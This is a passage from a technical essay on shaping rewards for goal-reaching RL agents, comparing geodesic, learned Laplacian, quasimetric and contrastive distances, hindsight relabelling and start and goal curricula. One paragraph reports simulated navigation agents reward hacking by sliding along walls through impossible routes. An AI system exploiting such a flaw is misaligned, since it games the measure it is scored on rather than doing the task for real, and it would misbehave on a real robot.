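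The grid agents, however, did almost as well without the geodesic reward. Jain and colleagues suspect that camera agents struggle because they have to learn to see and to plan at the same time. They therefore train a grid agent on the sparse reward and then have the camera agent imitate it. The resulting agent did better than the one trained directly with geodesic progress, although its teacher required additional training. This method still uses a map, but as part of the teacher's observations instead of the reward.

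A designer who knows the map can also skip trial and error. When Jain and colleagues trained a camera agent to copy shortest-path actions, it reached an SPL of 0.687 and succeeded in 76.7% of episodes. The agent rewarded for geodesic progress took longer routes but succeeded slightly more often.

Sax, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found a much smaller effect in *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors*. Their agents used image networks already trained on tasks such as estimating depth, and they reached an SPL of 0.74 with a sparse reward and 0.76 with an added progress reward. This fits the idea that seeing is the hard part. But the added reward measured progress in straight-line distance, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing a geodesic reward. The episode also ended automatically on arrival, and the agents had no action for ending it themselves, so they could not learn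 to end it immediately.

### Fading it out

Yokoyama and colleagues gradually reduced the geodesic reward to zero over the first 80 million of 150 million training steps. By then the agents had learned that continuing an episode could bring the final reward, and they kept going without the geodesic reward.

Yokoyama and colleagues wanted agents to find the fastest route, which may not be the shortest. A robot that can only drive straight or turn on the spot has to stop at every corner, while one that can drive and turn at the same time can take a wider curve without slowing down. Success weighted by path length (SPL) gives the curve a lower score because it is longer, and it doesn't penalise pauses or turning on the spot. The researchers therefore introduced *success weighted by completion time* (SCT), which replaces the two path lengths in SPL with the shortest possible time and the time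 the agent took.

| Robot | Success, constant reward | Success, faded reward | SCT, constant reward | SCT, faded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns only on the spot | 94.2% | 94.0% | 0.658 | 0.660 |
| Can drive in curves, 6 actions | 93.2% | 98.8% | 0.822 | 0.889 |
| Can drive in curves, 15 actions | 94.4% | 95.8% | 0.814 | 0.860 |

Fading the reward made no difference to the robot that turns on the spot, for which the shortest and fastest routes are nearly the same. Both curve-driving robots became faster, even on the episodes that all the agents completed. The success rate clearly improved only for the robot with six actions, since the margins of error overlap for the one with 15. So in this task the geodesic reward is necessary early in training but can limit an agent's performance later.

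### Walls the agent can't see

The geodesic reward depends on parts of the building that the agent hasn't seen. Suppose an agent stands between two identical doors and only the left one leads to the goal. The reward is positive for going left and negative for going right, but the agent can't see which door is correct. Over many buildings these rewards average out, and the agent can learn only what it can infer from visible clues, such as that a hallway usually leads further than a cupboard. With few buildings, it may memorise the layouts instead. Sax and colleagues trained agents in only four buildings, and those that learned to see from scratch did worse in new buildings than a blind agent. Their rewards didn't use geodesic distance, so memorising layouts isn't limited to geodesic rewards.

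Agents can also misuse a distance reward if they receive their latest reward as an input. Mirowski and colleagues gave their city agent this input, and warned that it might follow the rising rewards instead of learning to read the goal if distance rewards covered a large area. This was one reason they started training with nearby destinations. Yokoyama and colleagues' agents avoided this problem because they received their previous action but not their previous reward.

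Defenders of the third view can reply that the agent needs the map only during training. In testing, those agents used a depth camera and their own position, without a map or rewards. Yokoyama and colleagues also ran two agents on a real robot in an apartment, without any training there. The agent that could drive in curves took 48 seconds on average and the other took 74, over paths of 7.0 and 6.8 metres. This shows that a policy trained with geodesic rewards can work in an unmapped home, but the test had only 12 runs between two pairs of points.

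### Body, movement and wandering

Path length ignores which way the robot is facing, so a robot that has to turn around in steps of 10 degrees receives 18 small penalties before its first reward. These penalties total only 0.18, and the first move forward brings a reward of 0.24.

A designer can account for a round robot's size by shrinking the free space by the robot's radius before computing paths, but this doesn't work for a long body that fits through a gap only at certain angles. *Think before Go* trained its agent as a cylinder with a radius of 0.1 metres and then ran it on a four-legged robot. The paper reports that such a robot may get stuck close to furniture or scrape it with its hind legs, which the simulator doesn't model.

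According to *Think before Go*, geodesic progress also doesn't explicitly penalise wandering. A detour into a dead end and back incurs only the penalty of 0.01 per step. This small penalty is useful while the robot is exploring an unfamiliar building, but it also gives the robot little reason to stop going back and forth. The paper therefore adds a penalty for the distance travelled and another for returning to a place the robot has already visited.

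| Added penalty | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 0.662 |
| Revisits only | 91.6% | 0.706 |
| Distance travelled only | 91.4% | 0.681 |
| Both | 94.0% | 0.712 |

Either penalty alone made routes more efficient but lowered the success rate. Both together raised SPL by 0.05 and the success rate by only 0.6 percentage points, so wandering usually delayed the agent without preventing it from arriving. The penalties can also create a new local optimum. If they apply from the beginning, an agent that hasn't yet learned to find the goal can avoid them by standing still. The researchers therefore switched them on only after the agent had learned to make steady progress.

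### Sliding along walls

A geodesic reward also depends on how realistically the simulator handles collisions. By default, an agent in Habitat that walks into a wall at an angle slides along it. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) found that trained agents exploited this by sliding along walls on routes that seemed to pass through places where no robot could go. This was one reason why success in the simulator poorly predicted success on a real robot, and the predictions improved when the researchers switched sliding off.

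The reward encouraged this behaviour wherever sliding shortened the remaining path. If an agent pushes forward 0.25 metres at an angle of 30 degrees to a wall and keeps only the movement parallel to the wall, it advances about 0.22 metres. It earns nearly as much as for a clean step, with no penalty for the collision. A real robot would stop or damage something. The agents were reward hacking, but they did get closer to the goal along the free path, so the cause was the simulated physics and not a misleading distance.

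Most researchers have since switched sliding off. However, *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) examined several public code repositories and found that FGPrompt, an image-goal method from 2024, was still trained and tested with sliding on. *Think before Go* compares its own result with FGPrompt's 90.4% success rate, among others, so part of any difference between methods may come from the collision setting.

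### Training without a map

A robot learning in a real building may not have a map for computing the reward. Madhavan and colleagues call exact knowledge of the geodesic distance a strong assumption outside certain simulators, and they used estimates from the robot's camera instead. Their agent received a partial reward for seeing the target, or a larger object that is often near it, and this reward grew as the agent got closer to the object. One version measured the distance with a depth image, and the other used how much larger the object looked than when the robot first saw it.

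Madhavan and colleagues tested both on four existing object-goal agents in simulated rooms, with five runs each. For the best of the four, the depth version raised the success rate from 65.5% to 77.1% but lowered SPL from 0.244 to 0.150. For two weaker agents, it slightly lowered the success rate as well. They suggest that the agents spent time exploring around the larger objects before heading for the target. Estimating distance from the camera removes the need for a map, but unlike geodesic distance, the estimate ignores obstacles such as a table between the robot and the object.

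In other tasks the designer has a complete map but still can't compute the shortest path. Jain and colleagues also trained two simulated robots to carry a piece of furniture together through a home. Each position of the furniture has more than 400,000 possible combinations of other details, such as where each robot stands, so they considered an exact search infeasible. They instead rewarded progress toward the goal measured in rows and columns, ignoring the walls. The robots succeeded in 58.4% of episodes with this reward and 0.8% without it.

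## Fourth view: learn the distance from experience

A robot that moves around a building without a map still learns about the walls, because every step it takes connects two places and no step crosses a wall. In the corridor, the agent can step from (0, 0) to (1, 0) but never to (0, 2), although that square is only two units away. On the fourth view, an agent can build a distance from such steps, and this distance will follow the free path because the steps do.

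When the agent learns the distance from experience, the designer needs neither a map nor a formula for the obstacles. This approach also works for tasks where nobody knows how to compute a shortest path, such as turning a valve with a robot hand using only camera images. Its main weakness is that the agent can learn only from places it has visited, and an agent in a trap may never visit the places it needs to learn the way out.

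### Distances from a random walk

*The Laplacian in RL* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2018) treats states as points in a graph, with a link wherever the agent moves from one state to another. It gives each state s a short list of numbers φ(s), called an *embedding*, chosen so that linked states get similar numbers. The learned distance between two states is the straight-line distance between their embeddings.

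The numbers come from the *graph Laplacian*. In its simplest form, this is a matrix with each state's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every state, and in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, these numbers change as little as possible between linked states. The first eigenvector gives every state the same number, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and the next few make up the embedding.

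In the corridor, the 15 free squares form a single chain from start to goal. In the first useful eigenvector, the entry for the square i moves from the start is proportional to cos(π(i + ½)/15). The cosine falls with every move along the chain, from 0.99 at the start to −0.99 at the goal. The table compares the distance to the goal under several measures.

| Distance to the goal from | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (6, 0), below the opening | (6, 2), above the opening |
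|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 2 | 2.83 | 4.47 | 6.32 | 6 |
| Embedding with one eigenvector | 1.99 | 1.86 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.79 |
| Embedding with two eigenvectors | 1.99 | 1.92 | 2.04 | 2.24 | 2.05 |
| The same two, rescaled | 1.99 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.53 | 1.23 |

With one eigenvector, every correct move reduces the embedding distance to the goal, including moves along the bottom row that increase the straight-line distance. The start and the goal are two squares apart on the floor but at opposite ends of the embedding.

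Computing eigenvectors directly is too expensive when there are many states, and impossible when states are continuous. Wu and colleagues therefore train a neural network to minimise, apart from constants,

E‖φ(u) − φ(v)‖² + β E[(φ(u)·φ(v′))² − ‖φ(u)‖² − ‖φ(v′)‖²]

The first term pulls together the embeddings of u and v, two states that followed one another while the agent moved at random. With only this term to minimise, the network could give every state the same embedding. The second term, weighted by β, prevents this by pushing apart the embeddings of u and an unrelated state v′.

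Wu and colleagues tested the learned distance as a reward in three 15 × 15 grids (OneRoom, TwoRooms and HardMaze). They trained DQN agents with four rewards: the sparse reward, the negative straight-line distance, an equal mix of these two, and an equal mix of the sparse reward and the negative learned distance. In OneRoom, every reward that used a distance clearly beat the sparse reward alone. In TwoRooms and HardMaze, where walls make the straight-line distance misleading, the mix with the learned distance beat all the others. The same mix did best when they trained a simulated point mass and a four-legged robot to cross larger mazes.

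They added the sparse reward because the learned distance changed too little near the goal. The corridor has the same problem. With one eigenvector, the distance falls by 0.21 as the agent steps into the opening, but by only 0.04 on the last move to the goal.

### Rescaling the embedding

Adding more numbers to an embedding can bring the trap back, even though it should describe the maze in more detail. In the corridor, the second useful eigenvector is cos(2π(i + ½)/15), which has the same value at the start and the goal but a very different one halfway between. When the embedding includes both eigenvectors, the distance falls until (2, 0) and then rises, reaching 2.24 below the opening, so an agent that followed it would get stuck at (2, 0).

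Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, found this fault in several mazes, where the learned distance to the goal sometimes rose as the agent followed a correct route. They fix this by dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives more weight to the eigenvectors that change slowly across the maze. In the corridor, the second eigenvector then counts about half as much as the first, and the distance again falls all the way to the goal.

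If the embedding includes all the eigenvectors, the rescaling also makes the distance proportional to the square root of the *commute time*, the average number of steps a random walker needs to go from one state to the other and back. In the corridor, an untrained agent's commute time between any two squares is 60 times the number of moves between them, so ranking the squares by commute time puts them in the correct order. In mazes with several routes between two places, the commute time depends on all the routes, so it isn't always proportional to the length of the shortest one.

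Wang and colleagues compared the two versions in two grid mazes, with 391 and 611 squares, and two mazes in which the agent steers a ball, using several goals per maze and ten training runs per goal. Agents rewarded with the rescaled distance needed less than half as many training steps to reach the same performance as those rewarded with the unscaled distance. Replacing the network's estimates with exact eigenvectors made almost no difference to either version, so the unscaled distance did worse because of the measure itself rather than errors in learning it. Using more eigenvectors helped up to ten, which were enough.

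Even so, the unscaled version worked in Wu and colleagues' mazes with 20 numbers per state, so the fault seems to matter more for some mazes and goals than for others.

### Counting the steps between two states

A more direct method is to record a run, pick two moments i and j in it, and train a network to predict the number of steps j − i from the two states. Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, do this by minimising

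½ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))²

over pairs from the current policy's recent runs. They then train the policy with a reward of −d at every step, collect new runs, and update the distance. They proved that when the outcome of every action is certain, repeating these two stages can settle only on a policy that takes the shortest path. The proof assumes that each stage finishes with an exact result, which a network trained on samples can only approximate.

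A reward of −d at every step made waiting attractive when d was the straight-line distance, but it doesn't when d is the number of moves left to the goal. In the corridor, walking to the goal takes 14 moves and gives a total reward of −(13 + 12 + … + 0) = −91, while waiting for 14 moves gives −14 × 14 = −196.

Step counts from recorded runs have several faults, however. Suppose an agent goes back and forth between (0, 0) and (1, 0) for ten moves. The run contains pairs in which (1, 0) comes one, three, five, seven or nine moves after (0, 0). From their average, the network would learn that these neighbouring squares are more than three moves apart. Wang and colleagues object that such samples vary too much to give good estimates, and point out that Hartikainen and colleagues mapped their learned distance only in a simple S-shaped maze. The network would also underestimate long distances,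 because a run that ends too soon never records them.

The counts also leave out failures. Hartikainen and colleagues describe an agent with two routes to a goal. The short one takes two steps but succeeds only with probability p, and otherwise ends the episode. The long one takes three steps and always succeeds. Since only successful runs contain both the start and the goal, the short route has a distance of 2 even if p is 0.1. This is one reason they use −d as a reward summed over the run, instead of having the agent move to whichever state has the smallest distance. In a simulated valve-turning task, agents that directly minimised the distance failed to learn, although the task had no randomness. Hartikainen and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

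In the main experiment, a real robot hand with nine joints had to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using only small camera images as input. Ten times during the first four hours, a person looked at a set of recent images and chose the one closest to the desired result, and the state it showed became the goal. After eight hours the hand could turn the valve about as well as one trained with a hand-designed reward based on the true angle. In simulation, hindsight relabelling with a reward of −1 per step also learned the task when given the joint and valve positions, but not when given images. These results are good evidence that an agent can learn a useful distance from images, but weaker evidence about whether that distance avoids dead ends, since the valve task has no wall to get round.

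A learned predictor can also create new traps. Hlynsson and Wiskott trained a network on 10,000 steps of random movement through two rooms, and used its prediction of the coming reward as a potential. One version learned to predict rewards up to 64 steps ahead, and gave high values to a corner of the wrong room. They suspect these high values drew agents into corners when they used the same predictor in a four-room world. A version that predicted only the immediate reward worked better there, although it had slowed one of their two learning algorithms in the two-room world. To limit the damage from such errors, they gradually reduced the shaping reward during training.

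### Planning over remembered states

An agent can also use a learned distance to plan a route instead of turning it into a reward. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, start from the observation that goal-conditioned policies often reach nearby goals and fail at distant ones. Their method uses the states the agent remembers as stepping stones, in four stages:

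1. Train a goal-conditioned policy with a reward of −1 per step and hindsight relabelling. The Q-values then estimate minus the number of steps to each goal.
2. Draw a one-way link from each remembered state to every other that appears closer than a set limit, with the estimated number of steps as its length.
3. Add the current state and the goal, and find the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm.
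4. Send the policy to the first state on that route, then plan again.

If the agent in the corridor uses only distance estimates of up to 4 moves, it can still cover the 14 moves to the goal by going through (4, 0), (6, 2) and (2, 2). It doesn't use the straight-line distance, and the policy never has to plan past the next waypoint.

A goal that the agent can't reach has an infinite distance, which an ordinary network can't represent. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore turn the estimate into a classification problem. The network assigns a probability to each number of steps, and the last category covers everything beyond a maximum. After each step, they shift the prediction for the new state up by one to get the target for the previous state. If the new state is 4 steps from the goal with probability 60% and 5 steps with probability 40%, the previous state should be 5 or 6 steps away with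 the same probabilities.

Shortest-path search is very sensitive to errors in the links. Suppose the network wrongly estimates that (0, 2) is two moves from (0, 0). The search will pick this link because it is the shortest, and the agent will push against the wall, just as it would with the straight-line distance. Eysenbach and colleagues call such links "wormholes". To reduce them, they train several networks on the same data and use either the average or the largest of the estimates. Using several networks was essential when the agent worked from images, and the two ways of combining the estimates worked about equally well.

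In two simple mazes with random starts and goals, the policy alone failed to reach distant goals. With search added, the same policy reached goals more than 100 steps away with little drop in its success rate. It also moved away from the goal when necessary, such as to get through a hallway. The policy and its distance estimates were identical in both cases, so the improvement can be attributed to planning.

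### One-way doors

Distances in a Laplacian embedding are symmetric, meaning they are the same in both directions. This causes trouble when a robot can go one way but not the other. Suppose four rooms, A, B, C and D, form a ring. The door between A and B opens only from A, and the other three doors work both ways. The goal is in A.

| Room | Moves to A | Moves from A | Average of the two | Smaller of the two |
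|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent in B has to go through C and D to reach the goal. If the designer rewards progress by the average distance, the first correct move gets a reward of 0. If the designer uses the smaller distance, that move gets a reward of -1, so the agent has a reason to stay in B, behind a door it can't open.

Using the larger distance, 3, would solve the problem here, but no symmetric distance works in every case. Suppose all four doors are one-way, so the agent can move only from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Let AB be the symmetric distance between A and B, and so on. For the distance to fall on every step towards goal A, AB must be greater than AC. For goal C, AC must be greater than BC. For goal B, BC must be greater than BD, and BD greater than AB. Together, these conditions require AB to be greater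 than itself, which is impossible.

The Laplacian method has this problem because Wu and colleagues average the probabilities of moving in each direction. An agent that often goes from A to B but never back will still learn that the two rooms are close. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their version also assumes reversible moves, and that this assumption would be hard to remove because the matrix for one-way links can have complex eigenvalues. Eysenbach and colleagues avoid the problem by using directed links.

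### Quasimetric and contrastive distances

A *quasimetric* is a distance that may differ between the two directions but still obeys the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). The temporal distance under the best policy is a quasimetric, because going through y is always one possible way to get from x to z.

In *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023), usually called Quasimetric RL, Tongzhou Wang, Torralba and colleagues build a network whose output always obeys the triangle inequality. They train it to make the distances between randomly chosen states as large as possible, with the single restriction that the distance across any step the agent has taken may not exceed the cost of that step.

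In the ring with a single one-way door, the learned distance across each observed move is at most 1. The agent has never moved directly from B to A, so only the triangle inequality limits that distance, to 3, the total of the moves through C and D. Training makes distances as large as these limits allow, so the learned distance from B to A is exactly 3. The distance from A to B is 1 because the agent has made that move directly. With a reward of -1 per step, the negative of the learned distance is the value function of the best policy, and so the ideal potential for shaping.

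The method assumes the agent can repeat at will any step that has happened once, so it is best suited to tasks without randomness. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes a distance that also works when outcomes are random. It starts from *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to tell states that came later in the same run from states taken from other runs. With enough data, the network's score f(s, g) approaches log[p(g|s)/p(g)]. Here p(g|s) is the probability that an agent starting at s is at g later, with distant times counting for less, and p(g) is how common g is overall.

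This score isn't yet a distance, because it depends on how often the agent visits g. Subtracting it from the score of g with itself removes that dependence:

d(s, g) = f(g, g) − f(s, g) = log[p(g|g)/p(g|s)]

If the agent always reaches g in k steps, the distance is k × log(1/γ), or about 0.105 per step at γ = 0.9. For an agent that keeps circling the ring from A to B, C, D and back to A, the distance from A to B is 0.105 (one step) and the distance from B to A is 0.316 (three steps).

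Unlike a step count, the formula also accounts for failure. The two-step route that succeeds 10% of the time has a distance of −log(0.1 × 0.9²) ≈ 2.51. The safe three-step route has a distance of 0.316, so the agent would correctly prefer it.

The triangle inequality lets an agent combine runs. Suppose one run in the corridor goes from the start to the square below the opening in 6 moves, and another goes from there to the goal in 8. No run contains both the start and the goal, so step counting has no example of that pair. A quasimetric network can infer that the distance is at most 14, and a graph search can join the two runs in the same way. But the inequality also spreads errors. If the network's estimate is too short for one pair of squares on opposite sides of the wall, it must also shorten the distances between their neighbours.

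### What the agent can't learn from inside a trap

All these methods need data from both sides of the wall. Suppose the agent in the corridor has settled near the start and seen only the squares from (0, 0) to (2, 0). No recorded steps lead from these squares to the goal, so a graph search finds no route and step counting has no examples to learn from. Quasimetric RL has no observed steps to limit the distance, so ideally it would place every visited square as far from the goal as the network allows. These equal distances would be reasonable, but they wouldn't tell the agent which way to go.

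In practice, a network outputs a distance for every pair of states, including pairs absent from its training data. If its inputs are coordinates, (0, 2) is numerically close to (0, 0), so the network may predict a short distance between the start and the goal. The learned distance would then lead the agent into the same trap as the straight-line distance it was meant to replace. Hartikainen and colleagues accept that a learned distance is meaningful only for states like those in its training data.

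Most of the experiments avoid this difficulty by starting runs at random places. In the corridor, 8 of the 15 squares are in the opening or beyond it, so more than half of these runs would begin past the part of the route where agents get stuck. An untrained agent that begins at the usual start rarely gets that far in a short episode. Wu and colleagues found that agents did equally well whether the embedding was finished before training or learned along with the policy. They attribute this to the random starts, which let even a random walk explore their mazes efficiently, and they left harder exploration problems to later work.

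The comparison between rewards in their mazes is still fair, because the agents with the other rewards faced the same tasks. It shows that a good learned distance speeds up learning, but not that an agent that always starts behind a wall could learn such a distance.

Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*. They built two mazes for the four-legged robot, similar to those of Wu and colleagues but larger, and used distance in a learned Laplacian embedding as the reward. This reward could guide the robot to the goal when they learned the embedding from runs that started anywhere, but not when the runs began around a fixed place. In three grid mazes, the embedding was also much worse at representing the value function without random starts.

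### Exploring while learning the distance

Erraqabi and colleagues' remedy is to learn the distance and a set of exploration skills together. The embedding gives each state two numbers, so it forms a flat map. The robot learns eight skills, each rewarded for moving it in a different direction on this map. A second policy chooses a sequence of skills, and its reward is the distance on the map between where the sequence starts and ends.

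At first the map covers only the area around the start. The skills let the robot cross this area quickly, and random movement at its edge then provides data for extending the map. Training also shrinks the map along paths that the skills have often used, so repeating those trips earns less reward and the robot is encouraged to try other directions.

Over five runs, the distance the robot learned this way guided a new agent to the goal at least as well as the Laplacian distance learned from random starts. This is the best evidence among these experiments that an agent can learn a path-following distance without being placed throughout the maze. The conditions were somewhat easier than a fixed start suggests, because between runs the robot returned to its starting place only with some probability and otherwise continued from where it had stopped. The exploration phase also had no goal and no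 straight-line reward, so nothing pulled the robot into a dead end while it collected data.

In a related approach, Hartikainen and colleagues choose goals only from states that the policy has recently reached, and make the agent act at random for the last tenth of each episode so that it explores around the goal. When no human chooses the goal, the method picks the stored state with the greatest learned distance from the start. Simulated robots trained this way travelled further than those trained with DIAYN, a method that rewards variety among skills, but they moved over open ground without obstacles.

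A *curriculum*, which begins with easy goals, can help the agent learn accurate short distances. In simulated houses, Eysenbach and colleagues chose goals within four steps of the start 80% of the time, which improved the policy. They still chose starting points at random, so the agent didn't need the curriculum to get out of a dead end.

Offline data, collected before training, can also avoid the problem if they cover the route. Wang and colleagues tested how even this coverage has to be by starting more and more of the runs in the dead-end rooms of one grid maze. Under moderate changes, the learned distance remained accurate and agents rewarded with it did only slightly worse. The learned distance failed when the runs left so much of the maze unvisited that the visited states no longer formed a connected graph. Thin coverage of a passage may therefore be enough, but the learned distance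 leaves out any passage that no run has used.

The table shows where the runs began in each experiment and whether the agent learned to reach goals while it learned the distance.

| Experiment | Where runs began | Distance and goal-reaching learned together? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, mazes | Random places | Tested both ways, with equal results |
| Wang and colleagues, mazes | Random places, unevenly spread in one test | No, distance first |
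| Hartikainen and colleagues, S-shaped maze | Random places | Yes |
| Eysenbach and colleagues, 2D mazes | Random places | Yes, with planning added afterwards |
| Hlynsson and Wiskott, two rooms | Between the two rooms | No, distance first |
| Erraqabi and colleagues, ant mazes | Around a fixed place | No, distance and exploring skills first |

None of these experiments combines a fixed start behind a wall with an agent that is rewarded for reducing a distance it is still learning. A robot that has to learn in a real building faces both conditions. An inaccurate early estimate of the distance could keep the robot in a dead end, where it would collect little of the data needed to correct the estimate. The shifting representations in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* might drive it out, but they would stop doing so once every place looked equally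 unlike the goal.

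## Fifth view: drop the distance reward

On the fifth view, the designer stops rewarding distance and gives the agent only the sparse reward. The designer instead adjusts where the agent's runs start, which goals it practises and what it learns from failed runs.

The main argument for this view is that a misleading reward can be worse than none. In the corridor, a distance reward at the end of each episode made the opening much harder to find, because it taught the agent to move left. With a sparse reward, an agent that has never reached the goal doesn't improve, but it also doesn't learn to stay away from the opening. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) likewise reports that a simulated robot arm learned three tasks from a sparse reward but none of them from simple distance rewards.

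### Hindsight relabelling

The arm learned those tasks with hindsight relabelling. A run that misses its goal still shows how to reach the places it passed through, so the algorithm stores each step with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal the run did reach and recalculates the reward.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is trying to reach (0, 2). It receives 0 for a move that ends there and −1 for any other move. It makes five moves and ends at (3, 0).

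| Move | From | To | Reward with goal (0, 2) | Reward with goal (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Right | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Left | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Right | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Right | (2, 0) | (3, 0) | −1 | 0 |

Every move gets the same penalty under the original goal, but the last move avoids it under the new one, and Q-learning passes that move's value back to earlier squares. If the goal is (3, 0) and there is no discounting, moving right is worth 0 from (2, 0), −1 from (1, 0) and −2 from (0, 0). Moving left from (2, 0) is worth −2, so the agent also learns that this move was a mistake.

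The agent chose these moves while heading for (0, 2), so the method needs an algorithm, such as DQN or DDPG, that can learn from runs of a different policy. The new rewards are still correct, because the goal affects the agent's choices but not where the walls are.

Andrychowicz and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the new goals. Pairing each step with four or eight states that the agent reached later in the same run worked best. With four, one in five stored steps keeps its original goal. With more than eight, performance fell because too few steps kept their original goals.

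In the simplest test, the agent flips one bit per move until a row of n bits matches a target. DQN solved the task for up to 50 bits with relabelling, but only up to 13 without it. A distance reward also solves this task, since no obstacle makes the number of wrong bits misleading. In the three arm tasks, the robot had to push a box, hit a puck towards a target beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. DDPG solved none of these from the sparse reward alone, but solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling.

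### Why relabelling may never produce the far goal

Relabelling changes what the agent learns from a run, but it doesn't send the agent anywhere new. In 25-move episodes, an untrained agent reaches the square below the opening about one time in seven but almost never reaches the goal. After a few hundred episodes, it has many relabelled examples of reaching squares in the bottom row and probably none of reaching (0, 2).

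By then the agent might walk reliably to (6, 0) if given that goal, but the designer only ever gives it (0, 2). The network has to generalize to this goal from the examples it has. Most of those examples fit a simple rule of moving right if the goal's x is larger than the agent's and left if it is smaller. The goal has x = 0, so this rule leads the agent back to (0, 0), the square where the distance reward would have trapped it.

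This may partly explain why hindsight relabelling did poorly in the Sibling Rivalry mazes. Exploration was easier in the arm experiments. In the pushing task, the box and its target both started in the same 30-centimetre square, so the target was sometimes close to the box. At first, Andrychowicz and colleagues could train the lifting task only by starting half the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. Agents also learned faster when the goal varied between episodes than when it was always the same.

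### Starts that grow backwards from the goal

A sparse reward is also easier to find if the agent begins training next to the goal. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) traces this idea to Asada and colleagues' "learning from easy missions", which gradually moved the starting positions away from the goal.

In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) automated the process. They put the agent at the goal, have it act at random for 50 steps, and use the states it passes through as starts for training. The algorithm keeps the starts from which the agent succeeds in 10% to 90% of its runs. It has the agent act at random from these to produce the next set, and adds some older starts so that the agent doesn't forget how to reach the goal from them.

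In the corridor, an untrained agent that starts at (2, 2) reaches the goal within 25 moves in 58% of episodes. Once it has learned the top row, its starting position moves gradually back through the opening and along the bottom row to (0, 0). By the time it starts there, it already knows most of the way.

This curriculum avoids the trap because it defines nearness by random actions, which can't pass through a wall. The starts (0, 0) and (2, 2) are the same straight-line distance from the goal, so a designer who ranked starts by that distance would introduce both at the same time.

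Florensa and colleagues tested the method in two mazes and on a seven-joint arm that had to fit a ring over a peg or turn a key in a lock. They compared it with training from random starts across the whole area. Without the curriculum, agents succeeded from those starts about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, mostly when the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in its final position. With the curriculum, agents also succeeded from many distant starts. The difference was smaller in the U-shaped ant maze because the random starts covered a smaller space.

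They also tried adding a distance reward to the curriculum. It made little difference in the ring task and considerably worsened learning in the key task. Near the goal, the agent could already learn from the sparse reward, and farther away the distance reward led it to a local optimum. Since the rest of the method stayed the same, this is fairly direct evidence that a distance reward can hurt learning, though it did so in only one of the two tasks.

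The method has three requirements. The designer must be able to place the agent in any state, the designer must know one state that counts as success, and random actions must be able to lead both from the goal to the starts and back. Simulators usually meet the first requirement, but with a physical robot somebody would have to set up every start by hand. A one-way door can violate the third, because an agent taking random actions from the goal may go through it to places from which the way back is long.

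The starts also spread in every direction, so the agent may practise in many places that the real task never uses. In *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) add that the generated starts can be unrepresentative, which may slow the expansion or make the policy fit only some of the starts. To address this, they train several policies at once and periodically exchange the policies' critics.

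### Goals that move outwards from the start

If the designer can't choose where runs start, a curriculum can move the goal instead. Cho, Lee and Kim (2023) present one such method, OUTPACE, in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*. OUTPACE picks practice goals from states the agent has already visited, giving priority to unfamiliar states that take many steps to reach from the start.

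OUTPACE measures unfamiliarity with a classifier that separates examples of the desired outcome from visited states. In principle, it fits the classifier twice for each candidate, once with each label, and converts how well the two labels fit into probabilities p₀ and p₁. Uncertainty is 1 − |p₀ − p₁|. If the candidate is unlike all earlier data, both labels fit equally well, so each probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1, its maximum. If the candidate lies among familiar states, the "desired outcome" label fits badly. For example, if the fits are 1 and 0.1, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.09 and the uncertainty is 0.18. A further term favours candidates that resemble the desired outcome.

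OUTPACE trains a function f to estimate the number of steps from the start, and constrains f to change by at most 1 per step on average. Suppose the agent in the corridor has explored as far as (4, 0). That square has the highest f and is among the least familiar, so OUTPACE makes it the next practice goal. Random movement around it can then reveal (5, 0).

A curriculum that picked the visited square closest to the goal in a straight line would choose (0, 0), where the agent already stands. No other square would rank higher until the agent happened to reach (1, 2), 13 moves along the route. Ordering goals by straight-line distance therefore brings the trap back. The trap is milder, though, because the agent loses no reward by wandering to the right.

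Cho and colleagues compared OUTPACE with seven other curricula in three point-robot mazes, an ant task and two robot-arm tasks. Two of the seven, HGG and CURROT, use straight-line distance to measure how close their practice goals are to the desired outcome. Only OUTPACE consistently moved its goals from the start to the desired outcome. In some tasks, the average distance between its goals and the outcome rose at first, as it must when the route initially leads away from the outcome. Cho and colleagues attribute the strongest competitors' difficulties to the straight-line distance.

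However, the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Curricula that don't use straight-line distance also did worse than OUTPACE. Most competitors also trained on a sparse reward, while OUTPACE rewarded its agent with f(s) − f(g), a learned temporal distance. When Cho and colleagues replaced this with a sparse reward, OUTPACE's performance dropped. OUTPACE therefore combines the fifth view's approach to choosing goals with the fourth view's reward.

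### A single hard goal

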